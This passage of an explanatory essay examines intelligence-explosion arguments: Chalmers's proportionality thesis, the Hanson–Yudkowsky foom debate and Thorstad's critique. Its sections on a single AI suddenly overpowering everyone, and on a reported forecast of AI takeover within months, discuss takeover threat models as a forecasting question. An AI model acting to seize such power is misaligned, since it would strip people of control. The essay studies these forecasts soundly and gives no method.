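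Even a hundredfold gain in programming might not matter much by itself, so Chalmers added a second requirement that G correlate with capacities people care about, such as the ability to do science or wage war. He thought the correlation was more plausible for science than for happiness. He also noted that a system worse than people at most things could in principle start the same process if it were able to improve itself.

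His evidence for the thesis was brief. He pointed out that fairly small differences in ability among humans seem to lead to large differences in what they design. Alan Turing designed a computer, for example, while an average person designs nothing important. This suggests that returns to intelligence can be high somewhere in the human range, but it gives little idea of what happens thirty generations beyond it. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his critique, the philosopher David Thorstad later raised a similar objection, that the evidence is local but the argument needs the thesis to hold throughout.

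Data could test this premise more directly than the rest of the argument. Researchers could measure how much better each AI system in a series is at designing AI than the one before, and how much better its own designs turn out to be. They would have to separate the effect of a better designer from the effects of chips, money and people, since each generation usually gets more of all three. Economists study a related question when they estimate the returns to research.

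Such a test also requires a scale for measuring intelligence. Chalmers conceded that if the argument works on one measure, it almost certainly fails on some rescaled version of that measure. For example, scores of 100, 110 and 121 rise by 10% each time, but their logarithms, about 2.00, 2.04 and 2.08, rise by a smaller percentage at each step. He asked only that the measure fit people's intuitive sense of intelligence well enough for the conclusion to mean what it appears to mean. That requirement is reasonable in a philosophical argument, but two researchers who applied different scales to the same data could disagree about whether returns were diminishing.

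In Chalmers's argument, the thesis has to hold only for some class of systems, and only for as many steps as it takes to reach superintelligence. These restrictions make the thesis more believable but also harder to refute, because if gains shrank in one kind of AI, a defender could say the thesis still held for another.

### Who said "soon"?

The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers give the talk at the City University of New York and wrote a scathing account of it, in which the first premise was that there will "soon" be AI. He also thought that Chalmers started from the growth of computing power and extrapolated it to "a near future explosion of intelligence". If Pigliucci was right, Chalmers had made the same kind of forecast as Kurzweil, with even less support.

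The published paper contradicts this on both points, since it allows centuries for AI and rejects extrapolation from hardware. A published paper can differ from a talk, but a listener at the Summit also reported that Chalmers expected the Singularity to take centuries rather than decades. Richard Brown, a philosopher who was at the talk Pigliucci described, defended Chalmers in *The Singularity, Again*. Brown couldn't remember whether Chalmers had used the word "extrapolation", but was sure the argument didn't depend on it. As Brown recalled, Chalmers based the case for AI on evolution, arguing that people should be able to do at least as well as a blind process.

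The near date therefore probably came from the listener, though Chalmers's wording made the mistake easy. In ordinary English "before long" means soon, and anyone who missed him extending it to centuries would have heard a short-term forecast. Even Brown, who was correcting Pigliucci, wrote that Chalmers expected human-level AI in the "near-ish future". Pigliucci's impression about extrapolation probably came from the idea that opens Chalmers's paper. This is the idea behind Solomonoff's toy model, which Chalmers called a "speed explosion". It starts from the trend in processing speed, but Chalmers treated it as logically independent of the intelligence explosion.

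A favourable report of the Summit, *the leakproof singularity* (2009), praised Chalmers for bringing clarity to "the core argument for the inevitability of the technological singularity". This description omits the qualifier "absent defeaters", which Chalmers attaches to every line of his argument. With that qualifier, the argument does not show that anything is inevitable.

### What could refute the argument

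Pigliucci made two further complaints that would apply whatever date Chalmers gave. He said that Chalmers had refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++. The paper does define them, but its comparison with a mouse is only an analogy, so people might disagree about whether a given system had reached AI++. Pigliucci also said that "absent defeaters" reduced the argument to the claim that something is true unless proven untrue.

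Chalmers dealt with the second complaint in the published paper. He defined a defeater as something that stops systems from using a capacity they have. He pointed out that if anything that prevents a singularity counted as a defeater, the conclusion would be nearly trivial. If a nuclear war ended AI research in 2060, or governments banned AI+ and enforced the ban, the argument would remain untested. But suppose AI+ arrives, nobody interferes, the machines keep trying to build better successors, and each gain is half the size of the last. Then the third premise is false, and Chalmers could not appeal to a defeater.

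It is sometimes unclear whether a defeater has intervened or a premise is false. Suppose the gains stop because each generation costs ten times as much to train as the one before. This might be a shortage of resources, which is a defeater, or it might mean that the systems never had the capacity to produce a better successor at a feasible cost, in which case the premise is false. Chalmers acknowledged this ambiguity in a footnote and wrote that it would not matter much for his purposes, but it matters a great deal for testing the argument, since a shortage of resources is one of the more likely ways for an explosion to fail. "Disinclination" raises the same problem, because investors may lose interest precisely when returns diminish. One could fix this by deciding in advance how much money, energy and effort a fair trial requires.

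The first premise has a deadline of centuries, so nobody now alive is likely to see it fail. The other two allow only decades, so people could check them within a lifetime once AI exists, if they agree that it does. The economist Robin Hanson was suspicious of the long deadline, writing in *When Is "Soon"?* that Chalmers seemed inspired by scenarios of very sudden takeover but "tries to appear more general" by talking only about what might happen within centuries.

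Chalmers states the argument's conditions openly and concedes a long deadline. Someone who believes in an intelligence explosion by 2035 therefore cannot cite him for the date, and needs separate evidence that AI will come early and that the later steps will take years rather than decades.

### The 2012 symposium

The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* devoted two issues to commentaries on the paper. Chalmers counted 26 contributions, of which about four fully endorsed the claim that a singularity is likely, about eleven were sympathetic, three were mildly sceptical and seven were fully sceptical. He thought only three of those seven engaged with his premises in detail.

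Two contributors objected to the subject itself. The AI researcher Drew McDermott considered environmental catastrophe and nuclear war more important, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett was more worried about people's dependence on the internet. Chalmers replied that if there is even a 1% chance of a singularity in the next century, at least a hundred people should be thinking hard about it. He added that this leaves thousands free to think about the internet and millions to think about the environment. He used the 1% figure as an illustration, not as his estimate.

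The philosopher Jesse Prinz questioned whether humanity would last long enough to reach a singularity. Brown described a seminar at which a commentator named Jesse, evidently Prinz, argued that human extinction was more likely than a singularity. The possible causes he listed included a pandemic, an alien attack and a depressed teenager with a tiny nuclear weapon. In his published commentary, Prinz also argued that if superintelligent beings are likely to exist, they have probably created many simulated worlds, so we are probably living in one. He concluded that our creators would then be likely to destroy us before we built anything that could threaten them.

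Chalmers replied that superintelligent beings would probably run millions of simulations unobserved and collect the statistics afterwards, as scientists leave programs running overnight. Such simulations would pose little danger to their creators, who would have no need to end them early. As for pandemics and weapons, he was content to conclude that there will be a singularity absent defeaters. That conditional claim can be true even if a singularity is unlikely. If there is a 70% chance that humanity destroys itself first, the probability of superintelligence can't exceed 30%, even if every premise is true.

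McDermott objected to the inference from AI+ to AI++, writing that the argument was unsound because a series of ever smaller increases can approach a limit. Chalmers answered that his definitions rule this out, since each system in the series must exceed its creator by at least a fixed amount. Chalmers was right about the logic, but defining the series this way does not guarantee that such successors are possible, so McDermott's objection still gives reason to doubt the proportionality thesis. McDermott also argued that no method is extendible without limit. Chalmers replied that he needed extendibility only for the short step from AI to AI+, and that more intelligent systems would find new methods for later steps.

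Chalmers added that speed might make up for limits on intelligence. He imagined a being that could do in one second what hundreds of geniuses did in five years on the Manhattan Project. He thought this being would be at least as far beyond us as we are beyond dogs.

Hanson thought the conclusion was too weak to be interesting, which is nearly the opposite of Pigliucci's complaint. He argued that human intelligence is already rising through culture and the Flynn effect, the tendency of IQ scores to go up by about three points a decade, and that this would eventually lead to AI++. Chalmers replied that three points a decade adds up to only 90 points in 300 years, which might bring people to the level of AI+ but would not put them nearly as far above present humans as humans are above mice. The phrase "within centuries" therefore makes the conclusion stronger than Hanson supposed, because intelligence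 rising at the current rate would not reach AI++ in that time.

Chalmers called it "a mild disappointment" that none of the commentators had focused on the proportionality thesis, because he thought that his argument, and the prospects for a singularity, might depend largely on it. At least one of them, the AI researcher Igor Aleksander, came close. According to Awret's *Introduction* to the symposium (2012), Aleksander argued that increases in intelligence may bring diminishing returns in the capacity to design. Chalmers replied to Aleksander on other points, such as whether designers of superhuman AI would first need a complete understanding of their own minds.

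At a discussion in Berkeley, a teacher in the audience challenged the thesis by noting that what is true of designing machines might also be true of teaching people. Chalmers turned the remark into a parody of Good's argument. In the parody, a superteacher is someone we teach to surpass every existing teacher at every teaching activity. Teaching teachers is one of these activities, so a superteacher could teach even better teachers, and there would "unquestionably" be a teaching explosion. Yet people have taught teachers for thousands of years without one. Chalmers suggested that a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and that the capacity of the human brain probably limits how far the process can go. That limit may not apply to AI, because a designer of AI can change the machine that does the learning, which a teacher cannot do. People would have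 to measure whether a 10% better designer of AI produces systems that are 10% better at designing AI.

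## The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate: which evidence counts for an event without precedent

In 2008 nobody could measure whether a better designer of AI builds proportionately better AI, because people still did nearly all the designing. Late that year, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in a series of blog posts about what evidence could replace such a measurement. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and a transcript of their 2011 in-person debate. "Foom" is slang for an intelligence explosion that is fast and local. By "fast", Yudkowsky meant weeks or hours rather than years or decades. "Local" means that a single AI pulls far ahead of everyone else, instead of the whole economy speeding up together.

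Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century and that its impact would be almost unprecedented. But Hanson put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1%, and he thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%. In odds, 1% is 1 to 99 and 10% is 1 to 9, so one observation with a likelihood ratio of 11 would move a person from 1% to 10%. That is strong evidence but not extraordinary. However, they couldn't agree on which observations had ratios like that, or on whether the history of farming had any bearing on AI.

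### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson took the outside view, which means judging a case by the record of similar cases. The inside view means judging it by its own causes. The outside view usually works better for ordinary projects, because people who plan step by step tend to overlook the delays that held up earlier projects.

Hanson chose earlier jumps in the rate of growth as his similar cases. He saw long periods of steady growth, each ended by a rare transition to a much faster "growth mode". He counted perhaps four transitions: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. According to Foresight Institute's *Singularity part 2*, in his analysis the growth rate rose about 250-fold with farming and 60-fold with industry. The world economy now doubles roughly every 15 years, so these figures imply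 that it doubled about every 900 years under farming (15 × 60) and about every 225,000 years under foraging (900 × 250).

Another 60-fold jump would cut the doubling time to three months, and a 250-fold jump would cut it to about three weeks. In 2008 Hanson himself gave a somewhat shorter range, from a week to a month. He expected the transition to take a few years at most.

Hanson estimated the date of the next transition by counting doublings. At the rates above, the farming economy doubled about 11 times in 10,000 years, and the industrial economy has already doubled about 13 times in 200. He concluded that the next transition was perhaps overdue and would be substantially overdue in another century. In a later post, quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he loosened the forecast to a roughly decade-long transition sometime in the next few centuries, after which the economy might double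 every few months or faster.

An economy that doubled every month, as in this forecast, would be about 4,000 times larger after a year. Although Hanson was the more sceptical of the two, he therefore expected something that would deserve the name "Singularity". He doubted that a single AI would cause it and come to dominate.

For that question, Hanson used a different part of the record. He noted that our form of life seems to have eliminated every other form that once existed on Earth, but that farming and industry left competitors much less unequal. He attributed the difference mainly to information leaking more easily, which lets competitors copy whoever is ahead, and he thought this boded well for the future.

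The growth-mode forecast depends on very little data. It uses two jumps in the growth rate of the human economy, which differ in size by a factor of four, and estimates of output from times when nobody kept accounts. When Yudkowsky asked Hanson how surprised he would be if the pattern failed to continue, Hanson put the chance of that at between a quarter and a half.

### Abstractions with a track record

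Hanson trusted this thin record because he thought the alternative was worse. His concepts came from the study of economic growth, and many researchers had applied them to many different events. He complained that Yudkowsky relied on abstractions of his own that few other analysts had adopted.

Hanson's reason for this rule was psychological. According to the 2023 retrospective *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on foom*, he argued that people can't distinguish a theory that really accounts for past events from one they have unconsciously fitted to them, so only successful predictions can separate the two.

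Ajeya Cotra, who writes about forecasting AI, compares norms of this kind to the rules of a court in *Science and speculation* (2026). Courts exclude some good evidence, such as rumours about where a defendant was, because people could never agree on how much weight to give it. Science is similarly strict, and therefore slow. Svante Arrhenius estimated the warming effect of carbon dioxide emissions in 1896, but it took about eighty years for anything like a scientific consensus to form. Hanson's rule protects people from clever mistakes, but if an intelligence explosion were coming, anyone who followed the rule might also be late to recognise it.

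Hanson seems to accept this drawback. In a later post, *Foom Update*, he noted that people have usually waited for concrete examples of new things before working out how to control them, and that someone in the year 1000 could have done little useful thinking about how to control cars.

### The weak inside view

Yudkowsky accepted the outside view for problems drawn "from a barrel of causally similar problems". He also described a strong inside view, for problems whose parts are all precisely predictable. Engineers used it to plot the course of the first moon rocket before anyone had launched one. But he thought neither method worked when the underlying causes change. No past case contained a mind that could rewrite its own design, so people who looked for precedents would only argue about which cases were similar.

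Yudkowsky proposed a "weak inside view" for events without precedent. The forecaster pictures the causes at work and draws only loose, qualitative conclusions, and only where the arguments strongly favor one side. Yudkowsky was willing to say "Things should speed up here", but not that a doubling time should be cut in half.

Yudkowsky's main example was Moore's Law, which human engineers had kept going for decades with brains that ran at the same speed. If better-designed minds running a million times faster took over the work, they would do ten million years of thinking in ten calendar years. If chips still doubled only every two years, all that thinking would improve them just 32-fold. He wrote that he would be "downright indignant" if superintelligent engineers made slower progress than human ones.

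He was right that a trend can break when its causes change, but he also needed to account for a second cause, the difficulty of the problems. Engineers have used ever faster computers to design chips for decades, yet the doubling time did not shrink, because each generation of chips was harder to design than the last. A millionfold increase in speed would probably outweigh this effect, but an explosion would have to begin with modest increases, and a threefold increase might not be enough.

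The conclusion that progress would speed up also falls well short of the claim that one AI would overtake the world within weeks or hours. The weak inside view can support the first claim, which concerns only the direction of change. The second is about speed and who benefits, and Yudkowsky had said his method couldn't produce numbers. Hanson pressed him for the analysis that led from these general ideas to a single machine suddenly able to take over the world.

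The same gap remains in newer arguments. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), the writer Dan Williams notes that each of the usual claims about imminent superintelligence combines a view about where AI is heading with a view about speed and scale. People can have good evidence about where AI is heading and still be guessing about the speed and scale.

### Choosing the comparison

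A forecaster who takes the outside view has to decide which past cases count as similar. Statisticians call these cases the reference class, and choosing them can determine the forecast before anyone looks at the evidence.

Hanson asked readers to imagine UberTool, a company that would secretly use its tools to improve those same tools until it could emerge and dominate most industries. He thought the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying this. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build a set of tools that would rapidly improve one another. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. But the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson concluded that effective tools require thousands of small insights from a large community, and asked why a small team of AI minds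 should do better.

Yudkowsky replied by asking what distinguished Engelbart from the two times a "world takeover" had succeeded. One was the origin of life, when the first self-copying molecules began a search for better designs that eventually filled the planet. The other was the arrival of human brains. He thought no one could have foreseen the first replicator by extending earlier trends, because nothing in the previous nine billion years resembled it.

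These comparisons give very different rough estimates. Laplace's rule of succession estimates a chance from a short record by dividing the number of successes plus one by the number of cases plus two. If there have been a hundred ambitious tool-building teams and none took over the world, the rule gives the next one a chance of 1 in 102, or about 1%. For Yudkowsky's two takeovers in two cases, it gives 3 in 4, or 75%.

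Yudkowsky's reference class is a flawed source of base rates because he picked its members for having succeeded. A fair count would include every chemical cycle that died out and every clever species that never built a city. He used his cases mainly to show that such a takeover is possible, and they do show that. Hanson's class is also open to challenge, because Engelbart's tools never did the thinking for his team. If that is what matters, his failure is weak evidence about a machine that can do its own research.

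The choice of class matters just as much for dates, because the outside view can give Hanson very different ones depending on which trend he extends. In the podcast episode *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu described another extrapolation that Hanson likes to make, though they didn't accept its conclusion. AI has automated only a tiny share of the economy, so full automation would take centuries if that trend continued. Counting growth modes, however, suggests that the next transition may already be overdue.

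More cases would not remove this problem, because deciding which similarities matter still takes a view about causes. Hanson had such a view too. In an interview for The Blaze's *When will computers be smarter than humans*, he said that a typical factory needs only a few months to produce goods worth its construction cost. The economy can't double that quickly today because factories can't make human workers, but it could if they made AI systems that did all the work. This is an inside-view argument, and in some ways a better one than the argument from growth modes, since people can check how quickly factories pay for themselves.

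Asterisk Magazine's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) reports that the two groups remain far apart even when they have an incentive to find common ground, and suggests that the cause may be their starting beliefs rather than their beliefs about AI. A monthly doubling will seem absurd to someone who starts from two centuries of fairly steady industrial growth, but less so to someone who starts from the whole of human history, which already includes two jumps of that kind.

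### What would each theory forbid?

A causal story has a different weakness in that people can often adjust it to fit whatever happens. Every observation then has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it counts neither for nor against the story.

The weak inside view does rule out superintelligent engineers making slower progress than human engineers, but people could test this only after superintelligence existed. Until then, Yudkowsky's theory mattered for forecasting only if it also ruled out something that might happen sooner, and he rarely said what that would be.

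Years after the debate, Yudkowsky said that the language model GPT-3 supported his side because it was a simple system with broad abilities. He said he had argued that general designs would work across many fields, while Hanson expected each field to need its own training. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on foom* reports that a search of the book found no clear statement of that argument. Yudkowsky had written that a human-level AI would be able to learn many different jobs, but this doesn't imply that its design would be simple.

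Hanson's position could be just as flexible. In 2017 the program AlphaGo Zero reached superhuman strength at the board game Go without studying any human games. Yudkowsky took this as strong evidence that accumulated human knowledge would be no barrier to a fast-improving AI. Hanson called it a very small piece of evidence, because his view had always allowed narrow tools to improve quickly. He may well be right, but he hadn't said in advance how broad a tool would have to be before its rapid progress counted against his view.

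The growth modes also rule out little. Hanson gave a probability of a quarter to a half that the pattern would break, so a break would give him, in his words, only "one or two bits of surprise". One bit is the surprise of a coin landing heads, and two bits is that of two heads in a row. His modesty is commendable, but it means that neither man could quickly be shown to be wrong.

### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

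Yudkowsky tried to make the dispute more tractable in his 2013 technical report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, which he and Hanson included in their book. He identified the central question as the "returns on cognitive reinvestment", or how much additional intelligence an AI gains when it uses its intelligence to build larger, faster or better-designed minds.

Good had left open the possibility that progress levels off, which happens if each gain leads to another 0.8 times as large. If the ratio is 1.2 instead, the gains grow without limit. Economists later expressed the question of which would happen as a growth equation whose key number they could try to estimate.

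Yudkowsky thought several kinds of historical evidence were relevant to the question. The human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Brains use a lot of energy, so natural selection would not have kept enlarging them unless each enlargement brought a benefit that outweighed the extra energy it used. He took this as a sign that the returns on intelligence had not fallen sharply as humans evolved from apes. He also considered Moore's Law and chess programs, whose play had improved fairly steadily as their computers became exponentially faster.

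All of this evidence is hard to interpret. Yudkowsky thought that most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees lay in how their brains work rather than in brain size, which makes it hard to isolate how much a larger brain adds to intelligence. What is difficult for evolution may also be easy for engineers, or the reverse. The selection effect that weakened Chalmers's argument from evolution applies here too, because only a species whose brains had kept improving could ask the question.

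The examples also lack the most important feature, a designer that improves along with its products. Natural selection remained roughly as good a designer while it produced cleverer apes, and chip engineers thought at roughly the same speed while chips got faster. Yudkowsky argued that the curve should be steeper once the improvements feed back into the designer. To defend this step, he appealed to the economist Robert Lucas, who had warned that a statistical pattern may disappear when people change the conditions that produced it. For example, if burglars never rob a guarded vault, its owners still can't assume that it would be safe without the guards.

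The most useful part of the report was Yudkowsky's proposal that each side write down its curve of returns and state which possible curves it thought history had ruled out. This partly met Hanson's demand for theories that could be checked, although Yudkowsky mostly left the curves for others to draw. He still declined to give a date, writing, "I don't know which decade and you don't know either."

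### What later progress favoured

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on foom* reviews the book's predictions that events had begun to test by 2023. For each one, it compares how surprised each man's followers would have been by what happened, which is an informal way of estimating a likelihood ratio. The result was mixed, with Hanson slightly ahead.

Yudkowsky better predicted which kind of AI would work. Hanson admired Cyc, a project whose staff typed in facts about the world, and expected serious AI projects to import its knowledge. Yudkowsky called nearly all of that knowledge bogus. Today's leading systems take nothing from Cyc and far surpass it. Hanson also guessed that people would emulate human brains on computers before anyone built AI directly, because trend projections put emulation two to six decades away. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* notes that machine learning has advanced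 much faster than brain uploading.

Hanson better predicted how the AI industry would develop. AI systems in 2008 had many incompatible designs, so Yudkowsky expected that improvements to one would not transfer to others, which would help one project pull away from the rest. Hanson answered that new technologies usually begin in a confusing variety of styles and then converge. By 2023 most leading systems used the same basic design, the transformer, and an improvement to it could help with speech, text and images. Commenters disputed part of this assessment. One pointed out that merging two models by averaging their internal numbers generally requires them to share the early part of their training. Another sided with Yudkowsky on this point because developers mostly train new systems from scratch.

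Yudkowsky's clearest mistake was probably about computing power. He had estimated that a mind about as smart as a human's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or maybe even 1996. Hanson thought that AI advances when hardware becomes cheap enough for researchers to apply old methods more vigorously, and he gave new designs only a little of the credit for recent successes. Between 2012 and 2020, the computing power used in large training runs doubled about every six months, growing roughly 65,000-fold. Yudkowsky later said that researchers had needed so much computing because they weren't clever enough to find better methods. He may be right, but someone who had believed him in 2008 would not have expected what happened over the next decade. Commenters replied that better algorithms had since been contributing more than additional hardware, so his emphasis on algorithms may hold up better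 than his estimate about desktops.

It is harder to judge who was right about the role of human knowledge. AlphaGo Zero needed none, which favors Yudkowsky, but developers train language models on a large share of everything people have written, which fits Hanson's view that accumulated content matters. Language models are probably the better test because they are much more general than a Go program.

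This record partly supports Hanson's rule about tested abstractions. His successful prediction about standard designs came from economics, while Yudkowsky's failed one about computing power came partly from his own reading of human evolution. But Hanson's forecast about brain emulation came from trend projections, and it has fared badly so far. A handful of predictions, several of them about the same technology, can't show that one method is better. They also don't test the growth modes or the claim that one AI would suddenly overpower everyone else.

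Hanson's dates have held up less well. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he put human-level AI at least a century away, and in the Blaze interview he offered to bet that it would not arrive within thirty years. He could still be right, but recent progress has been faster than most forecasters expected. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with actual progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated progress more than AI experts did, while leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters typically start from base rates, so this result counts against the outside view, but it covers a short period and questions much narrower than an intelligence explosion.

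Yudkowsky has become more willing to talk about timing. He and five co-authors wrote *The Problem*, a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (Bensinger, tanagrabeast et al., 2025). They wrote that they would be uncomfortable ruling out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and "moderately surprised" if it were still two decades away. Like Vinge, they did not attach a probability to "surprised". The statement also returns to AlphaGo Zero as evidence that AI can pass quickly through the human range of ability.

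By then the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who revisited some of Hanson's arguments in 2018, had largely taken over the case for gradual change. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, Christiano predicted in November 2026 that progress would be very rapid very soon, with a possible takeover by AI systems within six to twelve months. This brings him much closer to Yudkowsky on speed. It doesn't settle whether one AI would get far ahead of all the others, since many AI systems could advance rapidly together, as Hanson expected the whole economy to do.

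## Thorstad's critique: who bears the burden of proof

Hanson and Yudkowsky started from such different expectations that the same evidence moved them by different amounts. In disputes like this, one side often says that the other has the burden of proof, and the philosopher David Thorstad says this of believers in an intelligence explosion. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), he argued that they make an extraordinary claim, that such a claim needs extraordinary evidence, and that its leading philosophical defenders have not supplied it. He called the growth assumptions behind the hypothesis "implausible" in that working paper and "undersupported" in the version he later revised for the journal *Philosophical Studies*. The revised wording is easier to defend, because an assumption can lack support without being unlikely.

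### The hypothesis he attacks

The singularity hypothesis has three parts. First, AI systems become able to increase their own general intelligence. Second, their intelligence grows at an accelerating rate for a sustained period, until it exceeds human intelligence by orders of magnitude. Third, this growth causes a break in human history, after which people's fate depends largely on how they interact with AI systems. Thorstad disputes only the growth, granting for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a meaningful concept and that AI may come close to the human level.

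Even fast exponential growth may be too slow for an explosion. Intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold if it grew 2% a year, and 20 years if it doubled every two years. Most models therefore use hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising and intelligence becomes infinite at a finite date. In a model from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

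The growth also has to last. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published a hyperbolic model in which world population reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, but growth then slowed, and Thorstad cites a projection that the population will level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

In the comments on the Global Priorities Institute summary, one reader asked why a few days of explosive growth would not be enough. Someone replied that growth that soon stops would resemble the rise in population since 1800, which was impressive but not a break in history. The reader had a point, though, because the number of doublings matters more than the number of days. Ten doublings make a thousandfold increase however long they take.

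### Five reasons for doubt

Thorstad opens with a panel that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence convened on the long-term future of AI. In a report published in a 2012 collection, its chairs, Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman, complained of a tendency to "dwell on radical long-term outcomes of AI research" and overlook other opportunities and challenges. Thorstad writes that the singularity hypothesis in particular drew the panel's ire. But the passage he quotes is about how much attention such outcomes get, which doesn't show that they are improbable. The panel also met years before anyone built a large language model. Thorstad acknowledges that a "nontrivial minority" of AI researchers endorse the hypothesis, and he doesn't rest his case on expert opinion.

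His first reason for doubt is the principle that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Believers must do more than show that such growth is physically possible or offer a few suggestive considerations. Until they provide "many excellent reasons", he thinks people should give the hypothesis low credence ("very low credence" in the 2022 version). In a footnote to the revised paper, he defines an extraordinary claim as one with a low prior probability. On this definition the principle follows from Bayes's rule, but it doesn't show that the singularity hypothesis has a low prior.

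The next reason is that good ideas become harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, yielded more than forty drugs that US regulators approved. By the 2000s it yielded less than one. Chip makers kept Moore's Law going from 1971 to 2014 only by using more labour and money, while their research productivity fell eighteen-fold. Thorstad thinks replacing human researchers with AI systems would not help, because the difficulty lies in the problems. But an explosion would also greatly expand the research workforce, since each improvement in AI adds to it. Falling productivity stops an explosion only if it outpaces that growth, which economists have tried to measure.

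Thorstad also expects bottlenecks. In his example, engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the remaining tenth, so the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. He concludes that a single bottleneck could halt an explosion, but his example shows only a ceiling on speed. Researchers would presumably work on the slow tenth next, and if they halved the time it took, the ceiling would rise to twenty times the original speed.

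His fourth reason is physical limits. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, they are hard to keep cool, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars. Limits like these guarantee that growth will end someday, but they don't show that it will end near the human level.

His last reason is that intelligence rises much more slowly than computing power. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who looked at chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, exponential increases in computing power had brought only linear gains. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

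However, these results depend partly on the scale. Chess and Go players use the Elo rating, on which every 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by about ten. A linear rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Thorstad invited believers to name a plausible measure of performance that has grown exponentially. Williams cites the length of certain software tasks that AI systems can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks take skilled people. This length has doubled about every seven months since 2019 and every three to four months since 2024. Believers can now point to more than linear improvement, although Thorstad could answer that the length of a software task is not intelligence, and that developers used exponentially more computing power to achieve these gains.

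The five reasons also overlap. Fast growth usually levels off because ideas run out, bottlenecks appear and resources are limited. Someone who sets a low prior because of this pattern has already counted those causes and shouldn't lower the probability again for each of them.

### The case against Chalmers and Bostrom

Thorstad objects that Chalmers's comparison of Turing with an average person is only local evidence for the proportionality thesis, and that it comes from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. He also thinks Chalmers confused intelligence with the ability to design things, because some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but couldn't have designed a computer.

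Thorstad thinks the example fails even if readers replace "intelligence" with design ability, as Chalmers allowed, because Turing was a far better designer than the average person and his machines may have had no design ability. These are good objections to the example, but they leave open whether the thesis is true of today's AI systems, which do have some design ability.

Bostrom's case is more detailed. He expresses the speed of progress as a fraction:

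rate of intelligence change = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort, weighted by quality, that goes into improving a system. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. If an AI system does its own design work, its effort may be proportional to its intelligence, I. If recalcitrance is constant, intelligence then grows exponentially (dI/dt = kI). Bostrom gets hyperbolic growth (dI/dt = kI²) by supposing that recalcitrance falls as 1/I, so that each unit is easier to add than the last.

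Thorstad finds several of Bostrom's reasons for expecting low recalcitrance plausible but too weak. People could probably improve the first emulation of a human brain quickly, give AI systems more to read and run them on better hardware. But these examples don't suggest that the gains would continue all the way to superintelligence. Thorstad remarks that humanity already has the Library of Congress, and "this knowledge has only taken us so far". Bostrom also suggests that a single insight could produce superintelligence, or that AI systems could improve themselves rapidly once their general reasoning was good enough. Thorstad considers both possible, but says that without further evidence they merely restate the hypothesis.

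Bostrom appealed to history to support the claim that recalcitrance falls as 1/I. He asked readers to suppose that a system's capacity doubles every 18 months under about constant effort, which he thought roughly matched Moore's Law and software advances. Thorstad answers that the effort was far from constant, since the research needed to double hardware capacity rose eighteen-fold.

This answer is weaker than it looks, because Bostrom defined recalcitrance as effort per unit, while Thorstad's figure is effort per doubling. If capacity doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, it grew about three-million-fold. The last doubling added roughly a million times as many units as the first for about 18 times the effort, so the effort per unit fell by a factor of tens of thousands. That is somewhat less than Bostrom assumed, but enough to give hyperbolic growth in his equation.

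Thorstad's case against Bostrom therefore depends on his other objection, that hardware capacity is not intelligence. If each doubling of hardware adds the same amount of intelligence, then effort per unit of intelligence rose eighteen-fold, and Bostrom's model produces no explosion. Neither has a scale of intelligence that would settle which description is right.

One commenter on the Global Priorities Institute summary suggested avoiding the intelligence scale. If investment made AI research labour cheaper fast enough, the amount of effective research could grow hyperbolically even while each improvement became harder. Machines could then do orders of magnitude more intellectual work than people. This wouldn't prove that they would become orders of magnitude more intelligent, but it might matter just as much.

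### What makes a claim extraordinary?

Suppose one reader gives the hypothesis a prior of 0.1% and another gives it 10%. Their prior odds are 1 to 999 and 1 to 9. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9 would raise the second reader to 50% but the first to only about 0.9%. The first would need a ratio of 999 to reach 50%, and the same evidence would put the second above 99%. Both would be following Bayes's rule, and each may think the other unreasonable. Telling them that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence doesn't help, because they disagree about how extraordinary the claim is.

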